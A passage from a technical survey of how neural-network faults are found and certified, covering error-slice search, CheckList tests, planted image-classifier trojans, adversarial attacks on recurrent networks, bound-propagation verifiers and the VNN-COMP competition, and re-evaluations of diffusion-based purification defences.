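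False alarms are easy to produce because these methods select errors. Plumb and colleagues give the example of a model that is 90% accurate on pictures of zebras with people. Given 200 such pictures, a search might return only the 20 that the model got wrong, and a user would conclude that the model always fails on pictures of zebras with people. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023), which studied how people interpret the groups these searches return, confirms that a description fitting most of a group may also fit many pictures that the model gets right. Different people also explained the same group differently. The user therefore has to test the explanation on new examples that fit the description, chosen without looking at the model's answers.

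### Tests written from a list of capabilities

CheckList starts with the explanation. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, designed it to help people test language models one ability at a time. The user fills in a grid with linguistic capabilities, such as handling negation, on one side and types of test on the other. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) describes the three types, which might look like this for a film-review classifier:

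- A minimum functionality test uses simple sentences with known answers. "The acting was not good" should be negative.
- An invariance test makes a change that preserves the label, such as replacing an actor's name, and checks that the answer stays the same.
- A directional expectation test makes a change that should move the answer in a particular direction. Adding "I walked out halfway through" should make a review more negative.

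CheckList's software also generates variations. A template with 20 nouns and 20 adjectives produces 400 negated sentences, so CheckList can test a construction that rarely occurs in the available data. It needs only the model's outputs and works on any language model, but the capabilities it tests are specific to language.

In Ribeiro and colleagues' user study, people with CheckList wrote twice as many tests and found almost three times as many bugs as people without it. In a separate study, the team behind a commercial sentiment model used CheckList and found new bugs it could act on, even though it had already tested the model extensively. These results suggest that giving experts a structure helps them find faults. They don't show that experts do better than automated search, because the comparison group in the user study had no search tool.

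The two approaches can miss different faults. A CheckList user would find the problem with Spanish reviews only by thinking to test other languages, while Spotlight found it only because the Amazon data included Spanish. It makes sense to use a search to find a possible explanation for the errors, then a CheckList test to check it on new sentences.

### Planted trojans and tools tied to a dataset

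A trojan is a hidden fault that someone trains into a model, so that a particular trigger produces a particular wrong answer. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted 12 trojans in a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, and tested whether debugging tools helped people discover the triggers. There were four of each type:

| Type | Example of a trigger | Training images affected | How often the trigger works |
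|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | A smiley pasted into the picture | 1 in 3,000 | 92–98% |
| Style | The whole picture redrawn to look like elephant skin | 1 in 3,000 | 82–100% |
| Natural feature | A fork that was already in the photograph | 1 in 1,500 | 31–43% |

For the natural features, Casper and colleagues changed only the labels. The network learned to call pictures with forks "cicada", for example.

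They first tried 16 saliency tools, which highlight the parts of a picture that influenced the model's answer. These tools had an advantage because they received pictures that already contained the patch. Most still had trouble locating the patch better than a simple edge detector, which uses no information about the model.

Casper and colleagues object more broadly that a tool that analyses a fixed dataset can reveal only how the model treats the features in that dataset. SliceLine, Spotlight and Domino were not in the benchmark, but they have the same limitation. Such tools may miss a trigger even when the dataset includes it. If forks were as common in ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures as in the relabelled training pictures, there would be about 33 of them. Spotlight's groups on ImageNet had a minimum size of 2%, or 1,000 pictures, so a search at that setting could easily overlook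 the forks.

Feature synthesis tools create the trigger from scratch. In the most successful existing method, an image generator generates a patch, which the tool pastes into various pictures. The tool then uses gradients to adjust the generator's input so that the network is more likely to give the target answer. SNAFUE, one of two new variants, then searches for real photographs that affect the network in a similar way, because people find these easier to describe.

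Casper and colleagues tested nine synthesis tools on 1,000 people, with 100 people for each tool and another 100 who saw the results of all nine. Participants looked at ten pictures for each trojan and chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. With any single tool, participants chose correctly no more than 50% of the time. Those who saw the results of all nine did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. None of the tools worked for the style trojans.

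Real debugging would be harder. The tools were given the wrong answer that the trojan produced, whereas someone inspecting an unfamiliar ImageNet model would have 1,000 classes to check and no list of eight possible triggers.

A 2024 competition added four trojans without providing the list for them. Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024) report in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* that two of the five entries identified all four secret triggers: a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. One of these entries, by Yun and colleagues, also beat the earlier record of 49% on the original 12 trojans, although style trojans remained unsolved.

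Both entries that found all four triggers compared the altered network with a normal one. For example, Nicolson's entry, TextCAVs, measured how sensitive each network was to a long list of concepts and kept the concepts that affected only the altered one. This is a sensible way to find tampering, but if the two networks learned from similar data, a natural fault is likely to be in both, and the comparison would miss it.

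### Planted faults and natural ones

Researchers plant faults because they can't otherwise know how many a tool has missed. The failure on Spanish reviews that Spotlight found and the bugs that CheckList's users found were natural, but nobody knows what else was wrong with those models. However, planted faults may be unusually easy to find. Casper and colleagues warn that trojans tend to create a strong link between trigger and answer, so finding them may be much easier than real debugging. The faults planted using Plumb and colleagues' drawings are even more extreme, because the models fail on almost every member of a weak group, whereas a natural weakness might only double the error rate.

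If planted faults are easier to find than natural ones, a tool that misses them is unlikely to do well on natural faults, but finding them doesn't show that a tool will. For experts, planted faults may be harder to find than natural ones. An insect expert wouldn't think to test whether a network labels a fork as a cicada, but a radiologist might well suspect that a network relies on chest drains. Trojans with arbitrary triggers are therefore a poor test of what an expert's list can find, and Domino's planted correlations are probably a fairer one.

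Another option is to hide information about a natural fault and see whether a search recovers it. D'Eon and colleagues did this with a model that guesses gender from photographs of faces. Spotlight had no access to the labels for race and age, yet it found groups made up mostly of young children, of Asian faces, and of Black faces in poor light. The hidden labels confirmed the differences in age and race. Spotlight also found a group of faces in profile, which d'Eon and colleagues had to identify by looking at the pictures because the dataset had no label for it.

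## How much a tool must know about recurrent and convolutional networks

Most of the methods described so far use only a network's outputs, or gradients that PyTorch and TensorFlow can calculate for almost any architecture. Other tools use much more detail about the network's internals, and how much this helps depends on the tool's purpose. An attack has to find only one failure, so a rough guide to where to search is enough, but a certificate has to account for every calculation in the network, because one mishandled operation can invalidate the proof.

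### Attacking a network that contains a loop

A recurrent network feeds its hidden state back into itself. The chain rule calculates gradients one operation at a time and can't be applied directly to a loop. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*, dealt with this by unrolling the network, which means writing it out once for each step of the input. With *g* for the calculation at each step, the hidden state after three words is

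$$h_3 = g(g(g(h_0, x_1), x_2), x_3)$$

This is an ordinary network with three layers that happen to share their weights, so the chain rule works again. It gives the Jacobian, a table of how fast each output changes with each input. Papernot and colleagues used it to attack a recurrent network that classified film reviews:

1. Choose a word in the review. The network represents it as a vector of 128 numbers.
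2. Use the Jacobian to find whether each number should rise or fall to weaken the current answer.
3. Search a dictionary of 10,000 words for the one whose vector differs from the original in the most similar direction, comparing only the signs.
4. Make the swap, and continue with other words until the answer changes.

The attack changed the answer on all 2,000 training reviews, replacing about nine of the 71 words in an average review. It did not enforce grammar, and in one review that began "I wouldn't rent this one", it replaced "I" with "Excellent". A reader would still call the review negative, but the sentence is no longer valid English.

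The attack needed very little knowledge of recurrence. Current frameworks unroll the loop automatically, and Papernot and colleagues point out that FGSM also works on recurrent networks if the loss is differentiable and the inputs are continuous. The harder problem was that only 10,000 vectors correspond to words, a constraint that comes from text rather than the architecture. TextFooler later succeeded against a recurrent network without using gradients.

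Unrolling is more useful when the network produces a sequence. In a second experiment, the network read ten steps of synthetic numbers and produced ten steps of output. Papernot and colleagues wanted to change one value at step 5 of the output and another at step 8. They used the Jacobian to identify the inputs to change, at steps 4 and 6, and left the rest almost unchanged. A black-box search would have had to find these connections between inputs and outputs by trial and error. The researchers give only one example, though, so the experiment provides no success rate.

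Long sequences can also shrink the gradient. If each step back through the network halves it, less than a millionth remains after 20 steps, and the attacker learns almost nothing about the first word. Long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), which Papernot and colleagues used for the reviews, reduce this problem with a memory cell that can carry information across many steps. The gates that control the cell make certificates harder to compute, as explained below.

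### Counting the neurons that a test activates

Software engineers often measure how much of a program's code their tests run, because a test can't reveal a bug in a line it never reaches. DeepXplore applied the same idea to neural networks by measuring neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold on at least one test input. It uses gradients to alter pictures so that they change the network's answer and activate new neurons. As Riccio and Tonella explain, the hope is that a tester can be more confident in a network after exercising all the parts that the measure distinguishes.

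The analogy with code is weak because a line of code usually has an identifiable job, whereas a network may spread one job over many neurons and use each neuron for several. A high count also doesn't guarantee good tests. Riccio and Tonella cite earlier work by Dola and colleagues in which invalid inputs affected measures such as neuron coverage, so a generator can improve its score with pictures that belong to no class. Harel-Canada and colleagues (2020) found that raising neuron coverage doesn't necessarily produce better tests.

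The measure also depends on how the tool counts neurons in a convolutional layer. Suppose the first layer applies 32 filters at each of the 784 positions in an MNIST image. The tool can count 32 neurons, one per filter, or 25,088, one per filter at each position. If it counts filters, and one strong response anywhere in the image is enough to cover a filter, a handful of digits may cover the whole layer. If it counts every position separately, neurons at the corners may stay uncovered because digits are never drawn there.

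In a recurrent network, the same neurons work at every step, so a count of activated neurons ignores the order in which they become active. The tool DeepStellar instead groups similar hidden states and models the transitions between the groups. Suppose the training sentences move the network from group A to B and then to C. A test sentence that moves it straight from A to C activates no new neuron but produces a new transition.

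This is a better description of what a recurrent network does, but the tester still has to choose the size of the groups. Almost every transition is familiar if the groups are very large, while almost every sentence produces a new transition if they are very small. A new transition isn't necessarily a fault, since the sentence may just be unusual, like the slightly grey digits that the automatic validity checkers rejected. It is more reasonable to use coverage to choose varied inputs for people to inspect than to score the network.

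### Carrying a bound back from the output

Certificates benefit more from knowledge of the network. Randomised smoothing doesn't need this knowledge, but it certifies only a smoothed version of the classifier. To prove something about the original network, a tool has to follow the perturbation set through the network's calculations. The interval method used earlier for synonyms does this, but it doesn't account for neurons sharing inputs.

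For example, a network might have one input *x* between −1 and 1, two hidden neurons, *a* = ReLU(*x*) and *b* = ReLU(−*x*), and the output *a* + *b*. ReLU is a function that leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. Each neuron's value lies between 0 and 1, so interval arithmetic gives an upper limit of 2 for the output. But *a* and *b* can't both be positive, so the true maximum is 1.

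Linear bound propagation can find this maximum. It works as follows:

1. Find the range of values that can enter each neuron.
2. Over that range, draw one straight line that stays above the neuron's function and one that stays below it.
3. Start at the output. To get an upper bound, replace each neuron with its upper line if it has a positive weight and its lower line if it has a negative weight.
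4. Replace the inputs to those lines with their formulas from the previous layer, and repeat until only the original inputs remain.
5. Find the highest value of the resulting formula over the perturbation set.

In the example, the upper lines are 0.5*x* + 0.5 for *a* and −0.5*x* + 0.5 for *b*. When the method adds them, the two terms in *x* cancel and the bound is 1. The bound improves because the method keeps *x* in the formula until the end, so opposite effects of the same input can offset each other.

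Ko, Lyu and colleagues (2019), in *POPQORN*, extended this method to recurrent networks and described theirs as the first robustness guarantee for them. After the last substitution, the score of a class is at most a linear function of all the inputs in the sequence. With $x_k$ for the original input at step *k*, $w_k$ for its final coefficients and *c* for the constant, the highest possible score in a box of size ε is

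$$c + \sum_k w_k \cdot x_k + \epsilon \sum_k \lVert w_k \rVert_1$$

The last norm is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients, because the worst change moves every input by ε in whichever direction raises the score. A similar calculation gives the lowest possible score. POPQORN certifies the answer if the correct class's lowest score is at least as high as every other class's highest. The lines in step 2 depend on ε, so POPQORN searches for the largest ε it can certify by trying a value, raising or lowering it according to the result, and repeating.

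### Why gates are hard

A gate is a number between 0 and 1 that controls how much information passes through. At each step, an LSTM calculates three gates and a candidate value from the current input and the previous hidden state. It then updates its memory cell $c_t$ and its hidden state $h_t$:

$$c_t = r_t\, c_{t-1} + i_t\, g_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \tanh(c_t)$$

The gate $r_t$ (usually called the forget gate) sets how much of the old memory to keep, $i_t$ sets how much of the candidate $g_t$ to add, and $o_t$ sets how much of the result to output. Each gate comes from the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the candidate comes from tanh, whose values lie between −1 and 1.

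The update multiplies two uncertain numbers that usually depend on the same input. Their product varies with both numbers, so no single line can bound it.

In the product sigmoid(*u*) × tanh(*v*), with *u* and *v* both between −1 and 1, the first factor (the gate) lies between 0.269 and 0.731 and the second (the candidate) between −0.762 and 0.762. Interval arithmetic therefore puts the product between −0.557 and 0.557. But if the same input drives both factors in opposite directions, so that *v* = −*u*, the gate is small whenever the candidate is large and positive, and the true range is only −0.557 to 0.207.

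Ko and colleagues replace the bounding lines with planes, which they find by gradient descent. Over the square where *u* and *v* run from −1 to 1, one plane that stays above the product is

$$0.18u + 0.20v + 0.21$$

With *v* = −*u*, this becomes 0.21 − 0.02*u*, which is at most 0.23. The plane's upper bound is therefore close to the true maximum of 0.207, whereas the interval's upper bound is 0.557.

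The errors add up over time. Suppose the memory cell starts at zero, keeps 90% of its contents at each step and adds one such product, with a new input each time. The table gives the upper bound on the cell's contents.

| Steps | True maximum | With the plane | With intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 2.28 |
| 10 | 1.35 | 1.50 | 3.63 |

A real LSTM is harder to bound because its forget gate is also uncertain, which adds another product, and its hidden state feeds into the next step's gates. Wide bounds at one step therefore give the next step's planes a wider range to cover, so those planes fit less closely.

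Experiments with POPQORN show the same growth. Ko and colleagues trained recurrent networks to classify MNIST digits supplied in 4, 7 or 14 pieces. For each digit, they calculated the largest box they could certify and ran an attack to find a change that caused an error. The size of the smallest change that causes an error must lie between these two sizes. The table gives their averages for networks with 32 hidden neurons, measured by the largest change to any pixel. "Plain" networks have no gates.

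| Pieces | Plain, certified | Plain, attack | LSTM, certified | LSTM, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0190 | 0.2561 | 0.0202 | 0.2546 |
| 7 | 0.0131 | 0.2424 | 0.0165 | 0.2635 |
| 14 | 0.0083 | 0.2891 | 0.0099 | 0.3148 |

The attack's changes were about 13 times larger than the certified size in both kinds of network with 4 pieces, and over 30 times larger with 14. Some of this gap may come from a weak attack, but the certified size fell by about half as the sequences grew longer, while the networks became no easier to fool with the attack.

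The LSTMs didn't have smaller certificates than the plain networks, so the planes worked well for the gates. But the LSTMs needed more computation. With 16 graphics processors, 1,000 examples took about four hours for LSTMs that read 4 pieces and a day for those that read 14. The experiments on plain networks took only about ten hours on a single processor.

Later methods were faster. Cert-RNN represents the possible inputs as a zonotope, a shape described by a centre and a set of shared unknowns. For example, if *u* is 0 + *e* and *v* is 0 − *e*, where *e* is between −1 and 1, the shared *e* means that *u* and *v* move in opposite directions. According to *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (2022), Cert-RNN obtained tighter bounds than POPQORN and ran at least 19 times faster. The survey also describes PROVER, which passes polyhedra (shapes with flat faces) through an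 LSTM.

POPQORN can also certify one step of a sequence while holding the others fixed, which helps with debugging. Ko and colleagues tried this on a network that sorts questions by the type of answer they need. In a question about a place, "mountain" was among the three words with the smallest certified distances, as one would hope. If the smallest distance had belonged to a word like "the", the network might have learned a spurious pattern. The distances apply to word vectors, though, and don't show whether any real substitute for "mountain" is that close.

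State-space models, newer relatives of recurrent networks, avoid some of the problem. In the simplest kind, the hidden state follows

$$h_t = A\,h_{t-1} + B\,x_t$$

where *A* and *B* are fixed after training. This update contains no curves and no products of uncertain numbers, so linear bounds pass through it without any loss, however long the sequence. Slack arises only in the non-linear operations before and after it. But selective models, such as Mamba, calculate parts of the update from the current input. This lets them choose what to remember, as gates do, and it brings back the products that make LSTMs hard to certify.

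### What convolution adds

Convolution doesn't create this difficulty. A filter only multiplies its inputs by fixed weights and adds them up, so linear bounds pass through it exactly. Building knowledge of convolution into a tool mainly saves computation.

A convolutional layer with 32 filters and 784 positions has 25,088 outputs. A tool that treats it as a fully connected layer with 784 inputs needs a table of about 19.7 million weights. If each filter covers 5 by 5 pixels, at least 96% of those weights are zero, because each output depends on no more than 25 pixels, and the rest are copies of 800 numbers. CNN-Cert, a certification method for convolutional networks, uses this structure to avoid calculating with the full table.

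The other parts of a convolutional network also need their own rules. A pooling layer, for instance, often keeps only the largest value in each small patch, which isn't a linear operation. Ko and colleagues note that CNN-Cert handles pooling layers and residual blocks, in which the input to a group of layers is added to their output. An earlier method, DeepZ, couldn't handle pooling. A tool that supports "convolutional networks" may therefore fail on one that contains a single unsupported layer.

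### One library for any graph

A general tool can include all these rules without being built around one architecture. The library auto_LiRPA treats a network as a graph of operations. It starts at the output and works backward, using a separate rule to carry the linear bound through each operation. If two paths lead back to the same earlier value, as in a residual block, it adds their coefficients. It treats an unrolled recurrent network the same way, as a longer graph.

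The library supports convolution, pooling, residual connections, recurrent networks, Transformers (the architecture behind most large language models), and functions such as tanh, sigmoid and sine, according to its developers' description in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). Anyone who builds a new network from these operations can use the library without deriving a new certificate.

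The specialised knowledge is now in the rules for individual operations. Someone still has to find a good pair of bounding planes for a gate, or a good bounding line for a new activation function. Even ReLU allows a choice of lower bound. If its input *z* can be either positive or negative, the line *αz* stays below the function for any slope *α* from 0 to 1, and the best slope depends on the rest of the network. α-CROWN adjusts all these slopes by gradient ascent to tighten the final bound.

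If the bound is still too loose, the tool can split the problem into two cases, one where a neuron's input is positive and one where it is negative, and prove the property in each. ReLU is exactly linear in each case, so the slack at that neuron disappears. This is called branch and bound, and the number of cases can double with every neuron split. Splitting the range of a sigmoid or a gate also helps, but the function stays curved in every part, so some slack always remains. Certificates are therefore easier to obtain for ReLU networks than for LSTMs, even with the same general software.

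### What general verifiers handle now

The annual competition best shows how far this has gone. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams took part in 2025, with 25 benchmarks. In 2026, 11 teams entered 13 tools, and the 30 benchmarks contained 553 networks. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The tool has to prove the property or produce an input that breaks it, and a wrong answer loses 15 times as many points as a correct one earns.

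α,β-CROWN, which combines auto_LiRPA with branch and bound, won in 2026. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%. Another entry, SuperSimple, is described by Ladner and colleagues as a deliberately minimal baseline. It runs PGD to look for a failure, then uses auto_LiRPA to try for a proof without splitting any cases. SuperSimple found 1,007 failures to the winner's 1,182, but completed only 544 proofs to the winner's 1,982. It also ran without a graphics processor, but the results still suggest that a standard attack finds most of the failures that the best verifier can find, while proofs need much more specialised methods.

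The table shows the percentage of problems that each tool solved in four benchmarks, counting both proofs and failures.

| Benchmark | Network | α,β-CROWN | SuperSimple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | Fully connected, 300 neurons | 100.0 | 49.5 |
| CORA image classification | Fully connected | 84.4 | 81.7 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | Convolutional, with residual blocks | 80.0 | 16.5 |
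| Networks trained for certification | Convolutional | 63.3 | 18.3 |

The low scores on convolutional networks reflect how the benchmark problems were chosen, so they don't mean that convolution itself is hard to verify. The CIFAR-100 benchmark excludes pictures that a basic bound could already certify, which left few that SuperSimple could prove. The last benchmark also favours difficult cases. In its author's test of 60,000 problems from the same six networks, with up to 1,000 seconds for each, α,β-CROWN left only 5% undecided.

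The guarantees also cover only small pixel changes. One of those networks classifies 83.5% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, and α,β-CROWN certified 66.0% when each pixel could change by up to 2/255. A similar network trained for changes of up to 8/255 classifies 57.2% correctly, and α,β-CROWN certified 35.5%.

General-purpose tools also have limits in practice. Several can accept recurrent networks, including α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and NNV, but none of the networks that Ladner and colleagues describe is recurrent. Even the benchmark that uses time series from sensors on aircraft components has convolutional networks, so the results don't show that the tools work well on LSTMs. The two vision Transformers have only two or three layers, and their designers changed the type of normalisation to make verification easier. In a database benchmark, the original system used one network's prediction to choose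 which network to run next. The tools didn't support this switch well, so the designers trained a single larger network instead.

Two networks can give the same output for every input and still differ in how hard they are to verify. A program called Relusplitter makes a network harder to verify by replacing stable neurons, whose inputs stay on one side of zero throughout the perturbation set, with neurons whose inputs can fall on either side. A verifier then has more cases to consider, but no black-box attack could distinguish the rewritten network from the original, because their outputs are identical.

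Some benchmarks add domain knowledge in separate modules and leave the shared verifier unchanged. One puts a generative network in front of a digit classifier, and the verifier treats the two networks as one. Small ranges of the generator's settings produce a family of slanted digits. The proof covers only digits the generator can produce, which may exclude some real handwriting. Another benchmark uses a network that predicts how to run a power grid, followed by layers that calculate how badly the prediction violates physical limits. These calculations are in the network because the competition's format for properties couldn't express sines and cosines.

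For each sentence in one text benchmark, the designers wrote variations, converted them all to vectors of 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box that contains them. The verifier has to prove that a small classifier gives the same answer everywhere in the box. A proof covers every variation the designers wrote and many points that match no sentence, but a new paraphrase might fall outside the box. The proof also doesn't cover the much larger network that turns sentences into vectors.

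Verifiers can contain bugs, so the competition includes problems with known answers. In the main track, 94 of NeuralSAT's results were either wrong or lacked a valid failing input, compared with one for α,β-CROWN. These errors matter more than an attack's because anyone can check a failing input by running the network on it, whereas a false certificate looks the same as a true one unless the tool provides a proof that another program can check. Ladner and colleagues list such proofs as a long-term goal.

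Vibecheck, the runner-up in 2026, suggests that the specialised work may be getting easier. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. It solved 3,108 problems in the main track and had no results marked as incorrect. An agent can get quick feedback on this work, as it can when breaking published defences, because other verifiers can expose a false proof by finding a failing input. Vibecheck also combines mostly well-known methods, so its success isn't evidence that an agent could devise good bounds for an unfamiliar architecture.

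## How much a tool must know about diffusion networks

A diffusion network repeats its denoising dozens or hundreds of times and adds fresh random noise as it goes. Every step has a gradient, so PGD should work on the network, but several published tests used poor gradients or counted a defence as safe after one correct answer.

Diffusion networks can clean an input before a classifier sees it, which makes them a defence. They can also be the model under test, as in programs that draw pictures from written requests. (Their use as test generators came up earlier.)

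### Adding noise and removing it

The forward process of a diffusion model needs no training. Each step shrinks the picture's values slightly and adds a little normally distributed noise. The noise from many small steps adds up to one larger dose, so a program can jump straight to step *t*:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\; x + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon$$

Here ε is random noise, and $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as *t* rises. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) uses a schedule of 1,000 steps in which the variance added per step, $\beta_t$, grows from 0.0001 to 0.02. After 100 steps the picture keeps about 95% of its original strength, and after 1,000 steps less than 1%.

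The reverse process is the part that learns. During training, a network $\epsilon_\theta$ receives noisy pictures and their step numbers, and predicts the noise in each. To go back one step, the program subtracts a little of the predicted noise and adds a small dose of fresh noise, *z*:

$$x_{t-1} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\beta_t}}\Big(x_t - \frac{\beta_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)\Big) + \sigma_t z$$

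The program repeats this until it reaches the first step. It can also take fewer, larger steps, which gives a similar but not identical result.

### Cleaning a picture before classifying it

*Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) introduced a defence called DiffPure. It runs the forward process partway to add noise to the incoming picture, then denoises the picture and passes it to an ordinary classifier. On CIFAR-10 it goes about a tenth of the way, or 100 steps in the schedule above. The added noise then has a standard deviation of roughly 40 brightness levels out of 255, while the attacker in the usual test can change each value by at most 8.

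Nie and colleagues proved that clean and attacked pictures become harder to tell apart as noise increases. But too much noise hides the object. In their experiments, accuracy on clean pictures fell steadily with more noise, while robust accuracy rose at first and then fell.

The same DiffPure purifier worked in front of convolutional networks and a vision Transformer without retraining any of them. DiffPure also doesn't assume a particular attack. On CIFAR-10, a network trained against changes inside the *L*∞ box scored 49.0% on such changes but only 4.8% on StAdv, an attack that shifts pixels slightly sideways. DiffPure scored 70.0% and 55.0% on the same two tests, although its scores came from a method of calculating gradients that later work found to be weak.

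The purifier is much less general in the data it can handle. It needs a diffusion model trained on the kind of picture the classifier will receive, so a model trained only on faces would be a poor choice for cleaning pictures of trucks. For the botnet records, someone would have to train a model on network traffic and stop it from returning impossible records. Nie and colleagues also note that purification is too slow for real-time use and can't correct changes in colour.

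### Gradients through a hundred steps

A white-box attack on DiffPure has to pass the gradient from the classifier back through every denoising step. Software normally does this by keeping all the intermediate values from the forward calculation, so memory use grows with the number of steps. *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025) reports that a 2 GB diffusion model can need 25 GB for just five steps on 256-by-256-pixel images. At that rate, 100 steps would take several hundred gigabytes.

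Testers have tried several ways round this. With BPDA, they calculate the gradient as if the purifier returned the picture unchanged. That is a fair approximation for JPEG compression, which changes the picture very little. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) finds that diffusion purifiers make much larger changes, even to clean pictures, so the approximation fails. Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which gets the gradient by solving a second equation. It needs little memory but depends on the accuracy of the numerical solver. Lee and Kim directly calculated the gradient of a surrogate, a purifier with fewer and larger steps, then tested the resulting pictures on the full defence.

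The choice made an enormous difference. Lee and Kim attacked DiffPure on CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8/255:

| Source of the gradient | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| BPDA | 81.45 |
| Adjoint method | 74.38 |
| Surrogate | 46.84 |

Kang, Song and Li (2023), in *DiffAttack*, avoided the approximation by recalculating parts of the chain when they needed them, a technique known as checkpointing:

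1. Run the whole purifier and save only the picture after each step.
2. Go to the last step, run it again from its saved input, and calculate the gradient through that step alone.
3. Free the memory, move back one step with the gradient, and repeat until the gradient reaches the original picture.

Memory use stayed almost constant, even for 1,000 steps. Kang and colleagues also worried that the gradient would vanish or explode through thousands of layers. They therefore added a second loss, which pushes each picture in the reverse process away from the picture at the same noise level in the forward process.

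Checkpointing is easy to get wrong. *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) reports errors in earlier attack code. In one, rounding can make the recalculated step run at a slightly different time from the original. A worse error affects purifiers with guidance, which compare the picture with the original input at each step and steer the denoising towards that input. This gives the input an extra route to influence the result, which the earlier code left out of the gradient.

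MimicDiffusion is a purifier that starts from pure noise and uses the input only as guidance, so gradients can reach the input only through that guidance. Its reported robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 92.26%. When Kassis and colleagues restored the missing gradient, they measured 27.73%, even though the defence took a majority vote over 128 runs.

### Ten tries at a random defence

DiffPure draws new noise each time it runs, so it can classify the same attacked picture correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. Attackers average the gradient over many runs to deal with this. The tester also has to decide how many runs count towards the score.

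Suppose the defence gives the right answer for an attacked picture in 90% of independent runs. A tester who runs it once will probably record a success. An attacker who submits the picture ten times needs only one error, and the chance that the defence is right every time is

$$0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$$

An attacker with ten attempts therefore succeeds about 65% of the time. *DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) argues that single-run tests understate this risk. A login page that blocks people after repeated failures could plausibly allow ten attempts, but a spammer can keep trying.

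The calculation applies to one picture, so a robust accuracy of 90% across many pictures isn't enough to predict the score after repeated tries. If every picture has a 90% chance of a correct answer, the score falls to 35% after ten tries. If the network always gets nine pictures in ten right and always gets the rest wrong, the score stays at 90%. A tester has to run each picture several times to tell these cases apart.

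The defender can also repeat runs and take a majority vote. With an error rate of 10%, at least six of ten runs are wrong in about one in 6,800 votes. But if the attack raises the error rate to 60%, at least six are wrong in 63% of votes, so voting is slightly worse than a single run.

### What the re-evaluations found

The table shows DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for two sizes of the WideResNet classifier, with changes of up to 8/255. The figures from Kassis and colleagues come from the February 2026 revision of their work.

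| Evaluation | Counted as a failure if | WideResNet-28-10 (%) | WideResNet-70-16 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | One run is wrong | 70.64 | 71.29 |
| Lee and Kim | One run is wrong | 46.84 | – |
| Kang and colleagues | One run is wrong | 46.88 | 45.31 |
| Kassis and colleagues | Any of 20 runs is wrong | 30.86 | – |
| Kassis and colleagues | Any of 10 runs is wrong | – | 17.19 |
| Kassis and colleagues | The vote of 10 runs is wrong | – | 39.45 |

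*ADBM* (2024) reports a similar figure for DiffPure, 45.83%, in the setting where Nie and colleagues reported 71.29%. The best adversarially trained network of the smaller size in the original comparison scored 65.24%, so the lower figure moves DiffPure from first place to well below that network.

On ImageNet, with a vision Transformer as the classifier and image changes of up to 4/255, Kang and colleagues measured a robust accuracy of 32.81%, down from the original 43.18%. Kassis and colleagues measured 21.09%, counting an image as a failure if it was misclassified in any of eight runs.

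The 17.19% is a harsher measure than it looks. Kassis and colleagues describe a test that checks ten runs after each step of the attack, for up to 100 steps, and stops at the first error. Over 1,000 runs, a defence with an error rate of only 0.1% would fail at least once 63% of the time. A picture that succeeds this way might rarely fool the defence again. The vote is a better guide because six errors in ten runs are much less likely to happen by chance, and Kassis and colleagues also prefer it for comparing attacks.

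With the vote, BPDA left DiffPure's robust accuracy at 72.27%, compared with 39.45% for exact gradients. The attack with exact gradients was plain AutoAttack. Adding the extra loss from *DiffAttack* gave the same 39.45%, and the specialised method from *DiffHammer* gave 38.28%, a difference of three pictures in 256. On the ImageNet Transformer, the extra loss made the attack weaker, with a robust accuracy of 42.21% instead of 32.81%. (*DiffHammer* did look better on CIFAR-10 when any error in ten counted, at 10.16% against 17.19%. Kassis and colleagues put this down to chance, but 18 pictures is a lot to dismiss.)

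A tool for testing purifiers needs detailed knowledge of diffusion in its interface, to calculate the gradient and handle the noise, but seems to need little in its search for adversarial inputs. Lee and Kim found AutoAttack weaker than PGD on DiffPure, which kept 63.60% accuracy under AutoAttack and 46.84% under PGD, and they recommended PGD. Kassis and colleagues blame poor results like this partly on standard attack code, which averages too few runs because it processes them one at a time.

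The work is still expensive. *Keep It Real* (2025) describes a successful attack on diffusion purifiers that took two A100 graphics processors two days.

Kassis and colleagues also changed the perturbation set. Their low-frequency attack alters neighbouring pixels together and limits the change with LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two pictures look. The purifier's noise easily masks sharp changes to single pixels but not smooth ones. DiffPure's robust accuracy fell to about 3% on CIFAR-10, even with a vote over 128 runs, and to zero on ImageNet. These scores don't belong in the table above because the attack can change a pixel by more than 8 levels.

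Newer purifiers may do better. *TARO* (Wesego and Rooshenas, 2026) repeatedly adjusts the picture towards a combination of denoised versions from several noise levels. Its strongest version also uses a learned model of what attacks look like. This version scored 90.10% against the low-frequency attack, while a DiffPure-style purifier scored zero, but the test used only 64 pictures.

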